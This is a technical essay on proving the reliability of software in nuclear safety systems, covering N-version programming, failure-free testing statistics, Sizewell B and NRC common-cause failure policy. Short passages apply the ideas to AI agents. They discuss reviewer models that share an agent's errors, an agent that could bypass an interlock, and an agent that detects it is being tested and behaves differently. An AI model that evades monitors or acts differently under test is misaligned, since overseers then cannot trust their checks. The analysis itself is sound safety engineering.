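Adding versions reduces failures less than it would if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for an invented but plausible distribution of input difficulty, in which a typical version failed 2 times in 10,000. A majority vote among five independent versions would bring the failure rate below 1 in a billion, but under their distribution it took seventeen versions. If more than half of all programmers would write a program that fails on certain inputs, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on those inputs.

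These results are averages over all the programs that people might have written. A particular pair could have faults that never coincide, but its owner would have to show that. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that if two versions each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, having separate teams write them does not justify claiming a 1-in-a-million chance that both fail, so someone has to measure the pair. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability aircraft controls need, because they would require an impractical amount of failure-free testing.

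### Forcing the designs apart

The Eckhardt–Lee formula assumes that both versions come from the same population of programmers, using whatever methods they like. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if a manager makes the teams work differently, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method, A and B, then has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

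P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard for each method, with the same 10 percent failure chance as before. If the hard inputs are identical, the chance of joint failure is 1 in 10,000. If half of them overlap, it is 1 in 20,000. If none overlap, the versions never fail together, which is better than independence.

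In theory, then, deliberate differences can prevent more shared failures than separate teams left to themselves, but people rarely know in advance which inputs will be hard for a given method. Littlewood and Miller found positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and negative correlation in another experiment, but researchers had planted the errors in the second experiment.

If method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, a pair with one version from each may fail together more often than two versions from A, even though different inputs are hard for each method. Diversity can also make errors in the requirements harder to catch. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separate teams would have had to limit their contact with the system engineers, and that contact helps catch such errors. An error in the requirements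 affects every version written to them. Both companies used different processors in the redundant computers.

### Language models that check each other

A plant owner who lets an AI agent recommend or take actions might have a second model review each one. This resembles two-version programming, and its value depends on how often the reviewer misses the errors the agent makes.

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one set of questions, they did so about 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher among the more accurate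 models, so buying the two best models available may mean buying two that make similar errors.

Unlike Knight and Leveson's measure, this one starts from cases where both models are wrong, so it does not show how often that happens. It also treats all wrong answers as equally likely, but some are nearly right, and accurate models may choose those more often. Answering multiple-choice questions is also not much like diagnosing a pipe break. But other measures in the same paper, including plain agreement, gave similar results. A reviewer that makes the same mistake as the agent will approve the agent's action, whatever the reason they share the mistake.

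Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions, and a reviewing model catches 95 percent of harmful actions in a general test. If the two models' errors were independent, one harmful action in 20,000 decisions would get through. But the agent's errors are actions that looked reasonable to a language model, so the reviewer may be more likely to miss them than the harmful actions in the test. If it catches only half of them, one harmful action in 2,000 decisions gets through. The reviewer still halves the risk, but ten times as many harmful actions get through as the owner would expect from the test. To estimate the benefit, the owner would have to test the reviewer on mistakes the agent has actually made.

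A more accurate pair of models can still be safer when the two share a larger fraction of their errors. If two models each err on 10 percent of cases and share half of their errors, both err together on 5 percent of cases. If two better models each err on 2 percent and share 80 percent of their errors, both err together on 1.6 percent, although the second model adds less protection than in the first pair.

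Similar limits apply when models write the software. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on software engineering, reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program now that language models have lowered the cost, which had been a major obstacle. But if one model writes every version, θ(*x*) becomes the share of that model's attempts that fail on *x*. Random variation between attempts would produce different code without making the hard inputs any easier. Using models from different developers is closer to Littlewood and Miller's forced diversity, though the correlated errors suggest that the covariance would be positive.

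### Backups with little in common

Separately written programs fail together because the same situations are hard for both. A backup is more useful if its chance of failing depends on something else. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when pressure pushes harder than the spring. It takes in no data, so an unusual sequence of measurements that makes a program fail doesn't affect it. The valve may fail because of corrosion or a badly set spring, but neither has much to do with what makes a programming task hard. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the covariance between the program's and the valve's chances of failing should be close to zero. The same reasoning applies to a physical interlock, such as a switch that cuts a motor's power when a valve reaches its limit.

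Different physical principles also help when no software is involved. Boiling-water reactors have several pumps that can add water to the core, and steam turbines drive two of them, according to *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Losing the electricity that the motor-driven pumps need would not stop the turbines in the same way.

Using physical equipment does not guarantee independent failures. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the difficulty argument to hardware, with operating conditions in place of inputs. Heat or vibration can make all components of one type more likely to fail at once, so they fail together more often than independence implies. As with software, forced diversity can remove that excess. Another advantage of hardware is that shared failures are often spread out over time,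 as Wyman and Johnson's *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* points out. If corrosion stops one valve in March and would stop an identical one in June, technicians have a chance to find the cause, whereas a software error can disable every copy within a second.

A valve and a computer can still share a mistake made before either was built. For example, if engineers calculate the wrong safe pressure, they may give both the same wrong setting. Different equipment can also become alike as owners replace it. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) warned that digital parts can invalidate the original license's assumption that a plant's systems are independent, in which case the owner has to redo the safety evaluation. Staff can easily overlook this when they don't know that a relay contains software.

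A simple interlock can keep a pressure below a fixed value, whatever an AI agent recommends, but it cannot check whether the agent is right that a sensor has failed. If the agent can change the interlock's setting or bypass it, the physical difference between the two systems provides little protection.

For decisions that need judgment, the backup may have to be a person, and the NRC accepts operator actions as one form of diverse means. People misread situations for different reasons than software does, but this helps only if they have independent information. An operator who relies on a display driven by the failed computer will probably be misled too. A gauge wired directly to the sensor gives the operator a chance to notice the failure.

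## Why software reliability is hard to prove by testing

An owner who could show that a digital protection system almost never fails would have less reason to build a diverse backup. Engineers express this as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective function fails when the plant needs it. Supporting a claim of less than 1 failure in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 demands. Turkey Point needed its sequencers four times in about three years, and at that rate 46,000 demands would take some 35,000 years. Real emergencies are too rare to supply the evidence, so the owner has to simulate the demands.

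A program with an error will usually fail every time it meets the triggering input. It still has a probability of failure because, as Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, nobody knows when the plant will next produce that input. The probability therefore depends on the environment as well as the program, so the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another.

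### How many demands without a failure

Suppose a program fails on each demand with probability *p*, whatever happened on earlier demands. The chance that it gets through *n* demands without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim with 99 percent confidence that *p* is below some limit *p*₀ needs enough demands that a program exactly at the limit would get through all of them no more than once in 100 attempts:

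(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.01.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *p*₀) ≈ 4.6 / *p*₀,

because ln(1 − *p*₀) is very close to −*p*₀ when *p*₀ is small. For 95 percent confidence, the 4.6 becomes 3.0. The last column of the table assumes that the tester runs one simulated accident at a time and that each takes five minutes.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence | Testing time, 99% confidence |
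|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 16 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 160 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 44 years |

A program has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 100,000 demands is ten times as reliable as the second row requires, but it still has a 37 percent chance of failing at least once in 46,050 demands. For a program that fails once in a million demands, that chance is about 5 percent.

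If the program fails during the test, its developers will want to fix it and continue. Littlewood objects that a fix can introduce a new error, and that nothing limits how bad it might be. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and start counting again from zero.

### What the tests have to assume

The formula works only if the program stays the same and the tests meet several other conditions, which Kuball (2024) lists in a presentation for the British nuclear operator EDF Energy. The tester must draw the inputs at random from an operational profile, a model of the demands the system will meet in use. No test may influence the result of another, and a correctness checker, or oracle, must catch every failure.

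Turkey Point shows how much test results depend on realistic inputs. A tester who first switched off the sequencers' self-test could have sent 46,000 signals without exposing the defect. With the self-test running, the defect was active nearly a third of the time, so ten signals at random times would have had about a 98 percent chance of exposing it.

A test can also affect later tests if the program keeps data from one demand to the next. Restarting the program before each test prevents this, but then the tests cannot reveal errors that build up over months of continuous running.

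Checking the result of a reactor trip test is fairly simple, because engineers can calculate from the simulated measurements whether the rods should have dropped. In other applications, checking the answer can take much longer than producing it.

### One failure in a billion

Aircraft makers need far lower failure rates than reactor owners do. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy would have to run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

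Developers sometimes hope to avoid lengthy testing by recording how quickly the failure rate falls as they remove errors, then projecting the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experimental program and found that developers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target failure rate. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Later errors take longer to find because testing tends to expose the frequent ones first. Littlewood reports that about a third of the errors in one set of large IBM systems were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years.

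Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence can change. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

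A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. An engineer who expects a million failure-free hours after that test must have expected close to a million before it.

Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence, such as the developer's record, could justify such a strong starting belief. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program on all *n* of its past projects, the chance that it will do so again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next program still has a 1-in-12 chance of not being reliable enough. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the next project may differ from the earlier ones. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong.

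Despite these arguments, testing can still demonstrate the nuclear figures. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate even the one-in-a-billion figure in 16 days. They doubted that many systems would qualify, since slow systems usually take longer to test. A reactor protection system meets only one of these conditions. It is rarely needed, but a realistic test has to reproduce minutes of changing temperatures and pressures. With a good simulator, testing can support claims of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, but not 1 in a million.

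Standards bodies disagree about whether to set a numerical reliability target for software. The aviation standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical requirement for software errors, because the committee behind it had no confidence in the available methods. But IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) thinks that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all, and that without it, developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

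### The claim for Sizewell B

British regulators had to settle on a reliability figure for Sizewell B, a pressurized-water reactor on the Suffolk coast whose primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code. In 1989 a member of Parliament asked whether it was wise for reactor safety to depend solely on computers, and the minister replied that the plant would also have a non-computerized secondary system, according to Hansard (1989), the parliamentary record. The nuclear inspectorate would not let the software operate until the owner, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate wanted a robust demonstration of excellent production, independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing.

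The original requirement was a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000. Nuclear Electric supported its case with evidence about the development process, analysis of the code, and tests. The analysts used MALPAS, a tool that examines a program's logic without running it. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes the tests that did run the program, which used a representative set of the plant's equipment connected to a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates.

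Littlewood explains why this evidence fell short. The MALPAS exercise was the largest of its type attempted, but it could not analyze some of the more complex parts of the code. The testing was intensive, but the tests were not statistically representative of real demands, so the failure-free formula did not apply. The experts had to combine the evidence by judgment, and they agreed that it supported 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in 10,000. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that the weaker figure was good enough. Littlewood also reports a statistical test of about 46,000 demands, but it was run after licensing.

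A critic could say that the regulator relaxed the target to fit the evidence, and could fairly ask why anyone had required 1 in 10,000 if the plant could manage with 1 in 1,000. But the experts did not certify a number they could not support, and the less demanding figure made the plant's dependence on its other protection explicit.

The hard-wired secondary system made this easier, and Littlewood suggests a way to calculate its value without assuming that the two systems fail independently. The secondary system is simple enough that its design might contain no errors at all. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it does contain one. The calculation makes the pessimistic assumption that, in that case, the secondary system fails every time the primary one does. If the primary system fails once in 10,000 demands, the two together fail no more than

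0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million demands. With the figure accepted at Sizewell B, the result would be once in 100,000. The calculation still assumes that the primary system's failure rate has nothing to do with whether the secondary design is perfect. That is easier to accept than independent failures, because whether a design is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. But someone still has to justify the 1 percent, and the method is of little use if the backup is complex too.

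*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reports the views of a study group that advised Britain's safety regulators. The group thought that only "quite modest" reliability can be demonstrated for software and that safety cases should not require more. It still expected computers to make other systems safer.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the present British regulator, still works this way. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) sets 1 in 10,000 as the best figure an owner can justifiably claim for any single computer-based safety system, or about 3 in 10 without a strong justification. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but expects the case to rest mainly on the quality of development and on independent checks. Where the most important functions need diverse systems and one uses a computer, at least one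 other should not. Code analysis also remains in use. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering firm Atkins will apply MALPAS to Britain's next nuclear plant.

### Estimating a probability or assuming one

The NRC staff have been less willing than the British to accept a failure probability for good software. The staff had too little experience to estimate the probability of digital common-cause failure, so Dorman proposed letting applicants assume a deliberately high probability, called a bounding value, and calculate how much such a failure would add to the plant's risk.

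Suppose an accident that the digital system must respond to happens once every 10,000 years. If the analyst assumes that the software fails in 1 of every 100 such accidents, and that nothing else prevents damage, the software adds one case of core damage per million years. If that added risk is acceptable, nobody needs to know whether the true failure rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The staff trusted bounding estimates like this one because the agency had used them in other areas. They rejected estimates that assumed a lower failure rate because of better design, since plant risk models contain no detail about digital hardware or software and cannot compare design techniques. For equipment of low safety significance, a qualitative argument that failure is unlikely can be enough.

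An owner who pays for better software gets no credit for it in the calculation. Idaho National Laboratory has been working on this problem since 2019. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes the project as a response to software common-cause failure, which is an obstacle to qualifying digital equipment. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the project's methods, BAHAMAS. The analyst lists the tasks in each phase of software development, estimates the chance of human error in each task, and rates the reviews that should catch the errors. The method then combines these estimates and ratings in a network of linked probabilities to calculate the probability that the software fails in a particular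 way.

This is evidence about process, so Littlewood and Strigini's objection applies. A careful team can still leave an error that matters, and there are few records to check the predictions against. Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses are demonstrations based on limited design and testing information. The method could still help an owner rank two designs, even if its absolute figures are unreliable.

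The Nuclear Energy Institute's (NEI) argument depends less on knowing the failure rate. In its *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), a draft written after the Commission widened its policy that year, the analyst identifies harmful actions that could occur in several redundant copies at once, sets a target for reducing the risk from each, and chooses safeguards to match. NEI objects to diverse backups as a standard remedy because they miss some sources of common-cause failure, add complexity, and divert resources from more important work. NEI also notes that the industry's average estimated core damage frequency fell tenfold between 1992 and 2020, alongside risk-informed programs. That supports using risk estimates to set priorities, but it does not test whether anyone can predict software failures. NEI's targets specify how much protection a plant needs, and an owner still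 has to show that the chosen safeguards provide it.

### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

The failure-free formula would work for an AI agent if the test conditions held, but those conditions are hard to meet. Running enough tests might be easier than for a protection system, since an owner can run many copies of the same model. With 100 simulators, 46,050 five-minute accidents would take less than two days.

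Reliability testing needs a realistic operational profile, which describes how often the system will face each kind of input. A reactor trip system reads a known set of measurements, and engineers can list the accidents that should trigger it. An agent that helps run a plant might also read maintenance logs, emails and its own earlier notes. Nobody can say how often each combination will occur, and an attacker may write some of the text. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, one test can also affect the next. Narrower machine-learning systems are easier to handle. In a case study of a machine-learning control system for EBR-II, an experimental reactor, Shorthill and colleagues compare new inputs with the training data. That comparison is much harder when the input can be any text.

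The formula still applies to an agent whose output varies, because *p* can include both the chance of a difficult input and the chance of a bad response to it. However, passing a test once does not show that such an agent will pass the same test again. To claim that it fails in one particular accident less than once in 1,000 times, the owner would have to run that accident 4,603 times without a failure.

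Reliability testing is harder to apply to models that are replaced often. Under Littlewood's cautious rule, a new version of the model is a new program, so the test count restarts at zero. Changing the agent's instructions or tools can also change its behavior. An owner could insist on a frozen copy of the model, as nuclear plants do with safety software, but would then give up later improvements and corrections.

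The tests also need a reliable judge. In a simulator, the tester knows whether a pipe really broke but may be much less sure whether the agent's advice was acceptable. If a second language model does the judging, it may share some of the agent's errors and mark them as correct. If the judge misses half of the agent's failures, 46,050 tests with no recorded failure would support only a claim that the agent fails at most 2 times in 10,000. If it misses nine in ten, the same tests would support only a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000.

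Finally, an agent may recognize that it is being tested. Ordinary software behaves differently under test only if someone built in a test mode, as at Turkey Point. A language model could notice cues in a simulator, such as unrealistic dates or accidents that happen too often, and respond more carefully than it would in a real control room. The tests would then measure the wrong behavior, and running more of them would not help. Testers can make simulations more realistic, but it is hard to prove that no cue remains.

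### Agent benchmarks and nuclear figures

The best-known measure of how well agents complete long tasks is the 50% time horizon from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put this at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and cautioned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. METR also uses an 80% horizon, the shorter length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

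An AI agent fails one in two attempts at tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, and one in five at its 80% horizon. The failure rate accepted for Sizewell B was one in 1,000, so the rate at the 80% horizon is 200 times as high.

That ratio does not mean that an agent would be 200 times worse at tripping a reactor. METR measures how long a task an agent can complete at a fixed success rate, while a nuclear regulator asks how often a system fails at a fixed task. An agent will usually do much better on tasks far shorter than its horizon, and recognizing low pressure is a very short task. METR also counts any unfinished task as a failure, whereas a protection system fails only if it does not act when the plant needs it. An agent could fail a task without causing harm, or cause damage while completing it.

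A longer horizon also gives little information about rare failures on easy tasks. If an agent passed all 200 representative tasks, the formula would show only that its failure rate was below about 1 in 44, at 99 percent confidence. An owner who wanted a figure comparable to the one for Sizewell B would need to choose a specific protective task, keep the agent unchanged, and test it on thousands of realistic demands with a dependable way to judge the results.

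## The NRC's defense-in-depth policy on digital failures

The NRC could not tell from testing or experience how often digital safety systems would fail together, so in 1993 it adopted a policy that does not require that estimate. An applicant assumes that a software error disables every redundant channel at once, then shows that the plant can still protect the public. The Commission relaxed parts of the policy in 2023.

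### From analog equipment to the 1993 decision

Before reactors had software, regulators already worried that redundant equipment could fail together, a concern Dorman dates to the mid-1960s. In early 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to check their designs for such failures, according to *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guide NRC staff use to review digital systems. The general design criteria of 1971, the basic federal rules for reactor designs, made applicants responsible for considering simultaneous, nonrandom failures of redundant parts. Criterion 22 required designers to use techniques such as functional diversity "to the extent practical."

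Applicants began proposing digital protection equipment in the 1970s. In 1979 the NRC staff published NUREG-0493, which assessed the protection system Westinghouse had proposed for its RESAR-414 design. The reviewers assumed that similar blocks of equipment failed together and checked whether another layer of protection would still work. Today's assessments follow the same pattern.

Defense in depth means having successive layers of protection, each meant to work if the one before it fails. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2021), the previous revision of the staff's guide, lists four layers in a plant's instrumentation: the ordinary control systems, the reactor trip system, the engineered safety features actuation system, and the displays that let operators monitor the plant. A single error in a computer platform that runs two of these layers can disable both.

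The problem became urgent around 1990 because designers of new reactors planned to use digital systems throughout. The staff described the difficulties to the Commission in a 1991 paper, SECY-91-292. According to *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (Campbell, 2022), a paper for NEI, the staff were concerned that nuclear plants had little experience with digital equipment, few standards covered its design, and there was little guidance on how to develop the software.

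In April 1993 the staff proposed four positions in the paper SECY-93-087. The Commission accepted most of them that July but loosened two, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' letter to the Commission's chair, *SECY-22-0076, "Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures"* (2022). The Commission classed common-cause failures of digital systems as "beyond design-basis" events, which are possible but too unlikely for designers to have to plan for under their usual pessimistic assumptions. Applicants could therefore use best-estimate methods, which assume realistic plant conditions. The Commission also dropped the staff's demand that backup displays and controls be "safety-grade," and replaced detailed instructions, such as hard-wiring them, with general guidance.

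The Commission thus considered the failure unlikely enough to allow a realistic analysis, but still required applicants to assume that it happens during an accident. That combination makes sense if the consequences are severe and nobody knows the probability.

According to Benner and Arndt, a National Research Council committee reported in 1997 that common-cause software failures are credible and that the NRC was right to require diversity. Its criticisms were about how the agency applied the requirement. The committee wanted the NRC to keep revisiting how it judges whether a system has enough diversity, to include software failures in plant risk estimates, and to compare its guidance with that of foreign regulators and the chemical and aerospace industries. It also listed case-by-case licensing and the adequacy of the technical infrastructure among its eight key issues. Nine years later,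 the industry's complaints about licensing included a problem that the committee had raised while endorsing diversity.

### What the Commission changed in 2023

By 2022 the staff thought the policy had worked but was too rigid. If a common failure could disable a safety function, the applicant needed a diverse means of performing that function, no matter how little the failure added to the plant's risk. A diverse means is another system or an operator action that is unlikely to share the failure. In SECY-22-0076, the staff asked the Commission to let applicants use risk estimates to show that they did not need an automatic backup. The Commission approved the request with edits on May 25, 2023.

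| Point | 1993 policy | 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess the plant | The applicant assesses defense in depth and diversity, and shows that it has dealt with vulnerabilities to common failures. | The same, but the assessment must be in proportion to the risk significance of the digital system. |
| 2. Analyze each failure | The applicant analyzes each assumed failure for every event in the plant's accident analysis, using best-estimate methods. | The applicant may use best-estimate methods, a risk-informed approach, or both. |
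| 3. Deal with the failure | If the failure could disable a safety function, a diverse means must perform the same function or a different one. | The applicant must show that it can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure is not risk significant. A diverse means is mandatory only if the failure is risk significant and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate. |
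| 4. Keep manual control | The main control room must have independent, diverse displays and controls for critical safety functions. | The same, for critical functions chosen with the help of risk information. The applicant may propose another approach if the plant is comparably safe. |

Under both versions, the diverse means may be equipment that is not safety-related, provided that its quality is good enough for the job.

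The Commission's edits, marked in the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, made the staff's draft stricter in some places and looser in others. Under point 3, the staff had written that an assessment "may" demonstrate that a failure is preventable, manageable or of little risk, and the Commission changed "may" to "must." Under point 2, the Commission added "or both" to the choice of methods. Under point 4, it added the reference to risk and the sentence that allows another approach. The staff had proposed neither and had argued against basing point 4 on risk.

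In its decision memorandum, as quoted in an NRC presentation, the Commission told the staff to apply the policy whichever licensing route an applicant chose and to finish the guidance within a year. The staff issued revision 9 of the Branch Technical Position in May 2024.

Much of the 1993 decision remains in force. Veil (2023), who headed the NRC's reactor regulation office, told the staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* that anything the new decision had not changed still applied. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had asked for this assurance because Dorman's draft left out the 1993 discussion of hard-wired controls. Veil gave the example that backup displays and controls still do not have to be hard-wired, which favors applicants. The committee and Veil were describing the same rule, under which the NRC had considered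 hard-wiring case by case since 1993.

### One assessment, step by step

Suppose the owner of a Westinghouse plant wants to replace the relays in trains A and B with computers that run identical software. The computers would trip the reactor and start emergency injection. The steps below apply the NRC's 2024 guidance to the largest pipe break.

In the assessment, the applicant first divides the system into blocks, which are sets of equipment or software whose internal failures should not spread to other blocks. A block can be a computer or a piece of code that does the voting. If several functions use the same block of code, the applicant must assume that an error in it disables all of them. The applicant can assume that blocks of a different design still work. Here the same trip and injection programs run in both trains, so the applicant assumes that the plant loses automatic shutdown and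 automatic injection together.

Before studying the consequences of a failure, the applicant may try to rule it out. One way is to build diversity into the system, for example by using a microprocessor in train A and a gate array in train B. Each train must then be able to do the whole job alone, and the two cannot share a power supply, a memory, or a maintenance tool whose failure could affect both.

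Another way is for the applicant to test the system completely, which means trying every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change of operating mode. This is practical only for very simple devices. A computer that reads eight sensors, each with 4,096 possible values, has about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations of inputs, even ignoring the order in which they arrive. At a million tests a second, trying each combination once would take more than two quadrillion years.

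The applicant can also propose another safeguard, such as a watchdog timer, a separate device that puts equipment in its safe state when the software stops responding. A watchdog would suit the reactor trip but not emergency injection, which has no safe default state. It also does not detect software that keeps running but produces the wrong output, as the Turkey Point sequencers did.

If the applicant cannot rule out the failure, it calculates how the plant would respond. It can use best-estimate methods, which start from realistic power, temperature, pressure and flow and take credit for equipment that the failure does not affect. The analysis need not assume a second, unrelated accident. For a postulated accident such as a pipe break, the radiation released must stay within federal dose guidelines, and the containment must hold. For milder disturbances expected during the plant's life,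 the limit on the release is ten times stricter. Without shutdown or injection, the plant would presumably fail the accident criteria for the largest pipe break, so the applicant needs a diverse means of providing those functions.

Plants already have separate equipment for an anticipated transient without scram, in which the control rods fail to drop when they should. The applicant can rely on this equipment to shut down the reactor if it does not share the software's weakness, works under accident conditions, and responds to this particular accident. The last condition could be hard to meet, because designers planned the equipment for milder events than a large pipe break. Even if the equipment could shut down the reactor, the applicant would still need to address injection.

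Operators could start the injection pumps by hand if they had time. For the largest break, Turkey Point's slowest crew would have started them less than a minute before the time limit. A human factors study, which tests whether people can do a task reliably under realistic conditions, might find that margin too small. Manual action would be much more likely to pass for small breaks, which leave more time. The applicant might also argue that a large pipe would leak before it broke and that operators would detect the leak. The guidance allows this argument if analysis of the pipe, the leak detectors and the procedures supports it.

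The manual controls also have to bypass the failed computers, because a start button that sends its request to the same software would do nothing. Reviewers look for controls that connect downstream of the equipment that could fail, and for displays that do not take their readings from that equipment.

If the crew cannot act in time, the owner can add a diverse actuation system, a separate automatic system that trips the reactor or starts safety equipment when the main system fails. It need not be safety-related, but the applicant has to show that it would work during the accident and would not fail for the same reason as the main system. The two systems may send conflicting commands to the same valve, so the designer has to set priorities that put the safety function first. If one module selects between the commands, both systems depend on that module.

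Westinghouse's AP1000 has a diverse actuation system alongside its computer-based protection system. It is not safety-related and is built differently from the main system. It trips the reactor by cutting power to the control rod drives at a different point from the reactor trip breakers, and it can start some of the passive cooling equipment. Operators also have manual controls that bypass the main system's cabinets.

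Since 2023 the owner has also had the option of showing that the failure adds little risk. The risk analyst usually assumes that the software always fails when needed and calculates the resulting increase in the frequency of core damage. Reviewers treat the failure as not risk significant if that frequency rises by less than one in a million per year and the frequency of a large early release of radiation rises by less than one in ten million per year.

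Suppose that the largest break happens once in 100,000 years and that crews start injection too late half the time. The software failure then adds

0.00001 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.000005

cases of core damage per year, five times the limit. Reviewers may accept an assumed failure probability below 1 if the applicant justifies it and shows that the plant still has enough defense in depth. With a probability of 1 in 10, the figure would fall to half the limit. Every other accident that the same failure affects would add to the total.

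If the total stays below the limits and the applicant shows that adequate safety margins remain, ordinary design checks are enough and the applicant does not need a diverse automatic system. If the total is too high, the applicant can still avoid a diverse system by showing that other measures prevent or contain the failure. The evidence must be stronger when the risk is greater.

The last step applies regardless of the calculated risk. The owner must give the operators displays and controls, independent of the new computers, for the plant's critical safety functions. In existing American reactors, these functions are controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant, isolating the containment and keeping it intact. The controls must operate a whole system or division at once, so that the crew need not operate each valve separately. The owner must also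 write procedures and train the crew to use them.

### Actions that nothing called for

A software error can also cause spurious actuation, such as starting injection during normal operation or closing valves that the plant needs open. Both recent revisions of the staff's guide cover this.

An applicant must assume that the protection system fails to act during an accident, because that is when it matters most. The applicant treats a spurious action as the initiating event, with no other accident under way. Its consequences must stay within the limits already set in the plant's safety analysis. Otherwise, the applicant must prevent or mitigate the action, or show that the risk is small.

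Spurious actions are usually easier to notice than hidden failures, because instruments show when a pump starts by itself. But some errors may cause a spurious action only under particular plant conditions, so passing a startup test does not rule them out. NRC staff also warn that a partial action can be worse than none. If one division of emergency cooling starts but the display wrongly shows that all of them have, operators may take longer to find the problem than if no signal had gone out. An assessment that considers only total failure would miss this case.

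Shared equipment makes spurious actions harder to predict. If a single platform runs both the feedwater pumps and the turbine, an error could disturb both in a combination that the original safety analysis did not cover, whereas an error in a separate controller would affect only one system. Reviewers therefore look most closely at equipment that is not safety-related but is connected to safety equipment, and then at systems that can affect the nuclear reaction.

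### Less important systems

Few digital systems in a plant are as important as the reactor trip, so Revision 8 of the guide, from 2021, graded the staff's review by each system's safety significance. Revision 9 keeps three grades. The guide uses the chiller as an example, and the office ventilation is an illustration.

| Safety significance | Example | What the applicant provides |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reactor trip system | A detailed defense-in-depth and diversity assessment |
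| Lower | Chiller that cools the control room | At least a qualitative argument that common failure is sufficiently unlikely |
| Lowest | Ventilation controls for an office building | An analysis showing that failure could not harm a safety function or leave the plant in a condition that operators cannot reasonably manage |

The chiller is safety-related, but if it fails, operators can use procedures or other equipment to control the temperature, and they can shut the plant down. A qualitative argument for such a system is based on its design features, the quality of its development and its operating history. A good operating history can make up for some uncertainty about the other two.

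Reviewers assess a group of connected systems by the standard for the most important one, so an owner who links an unimportant controller to a protection system may have to assess the controller much more thoroughly. NEI asked for an exception where data flows only out of the safety system, arguing that the receiving equipment could not then affect safety. The NRC staff declined in *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, saying that they could not define safe conditions for every possible design and that shared information can also be a source of failure.

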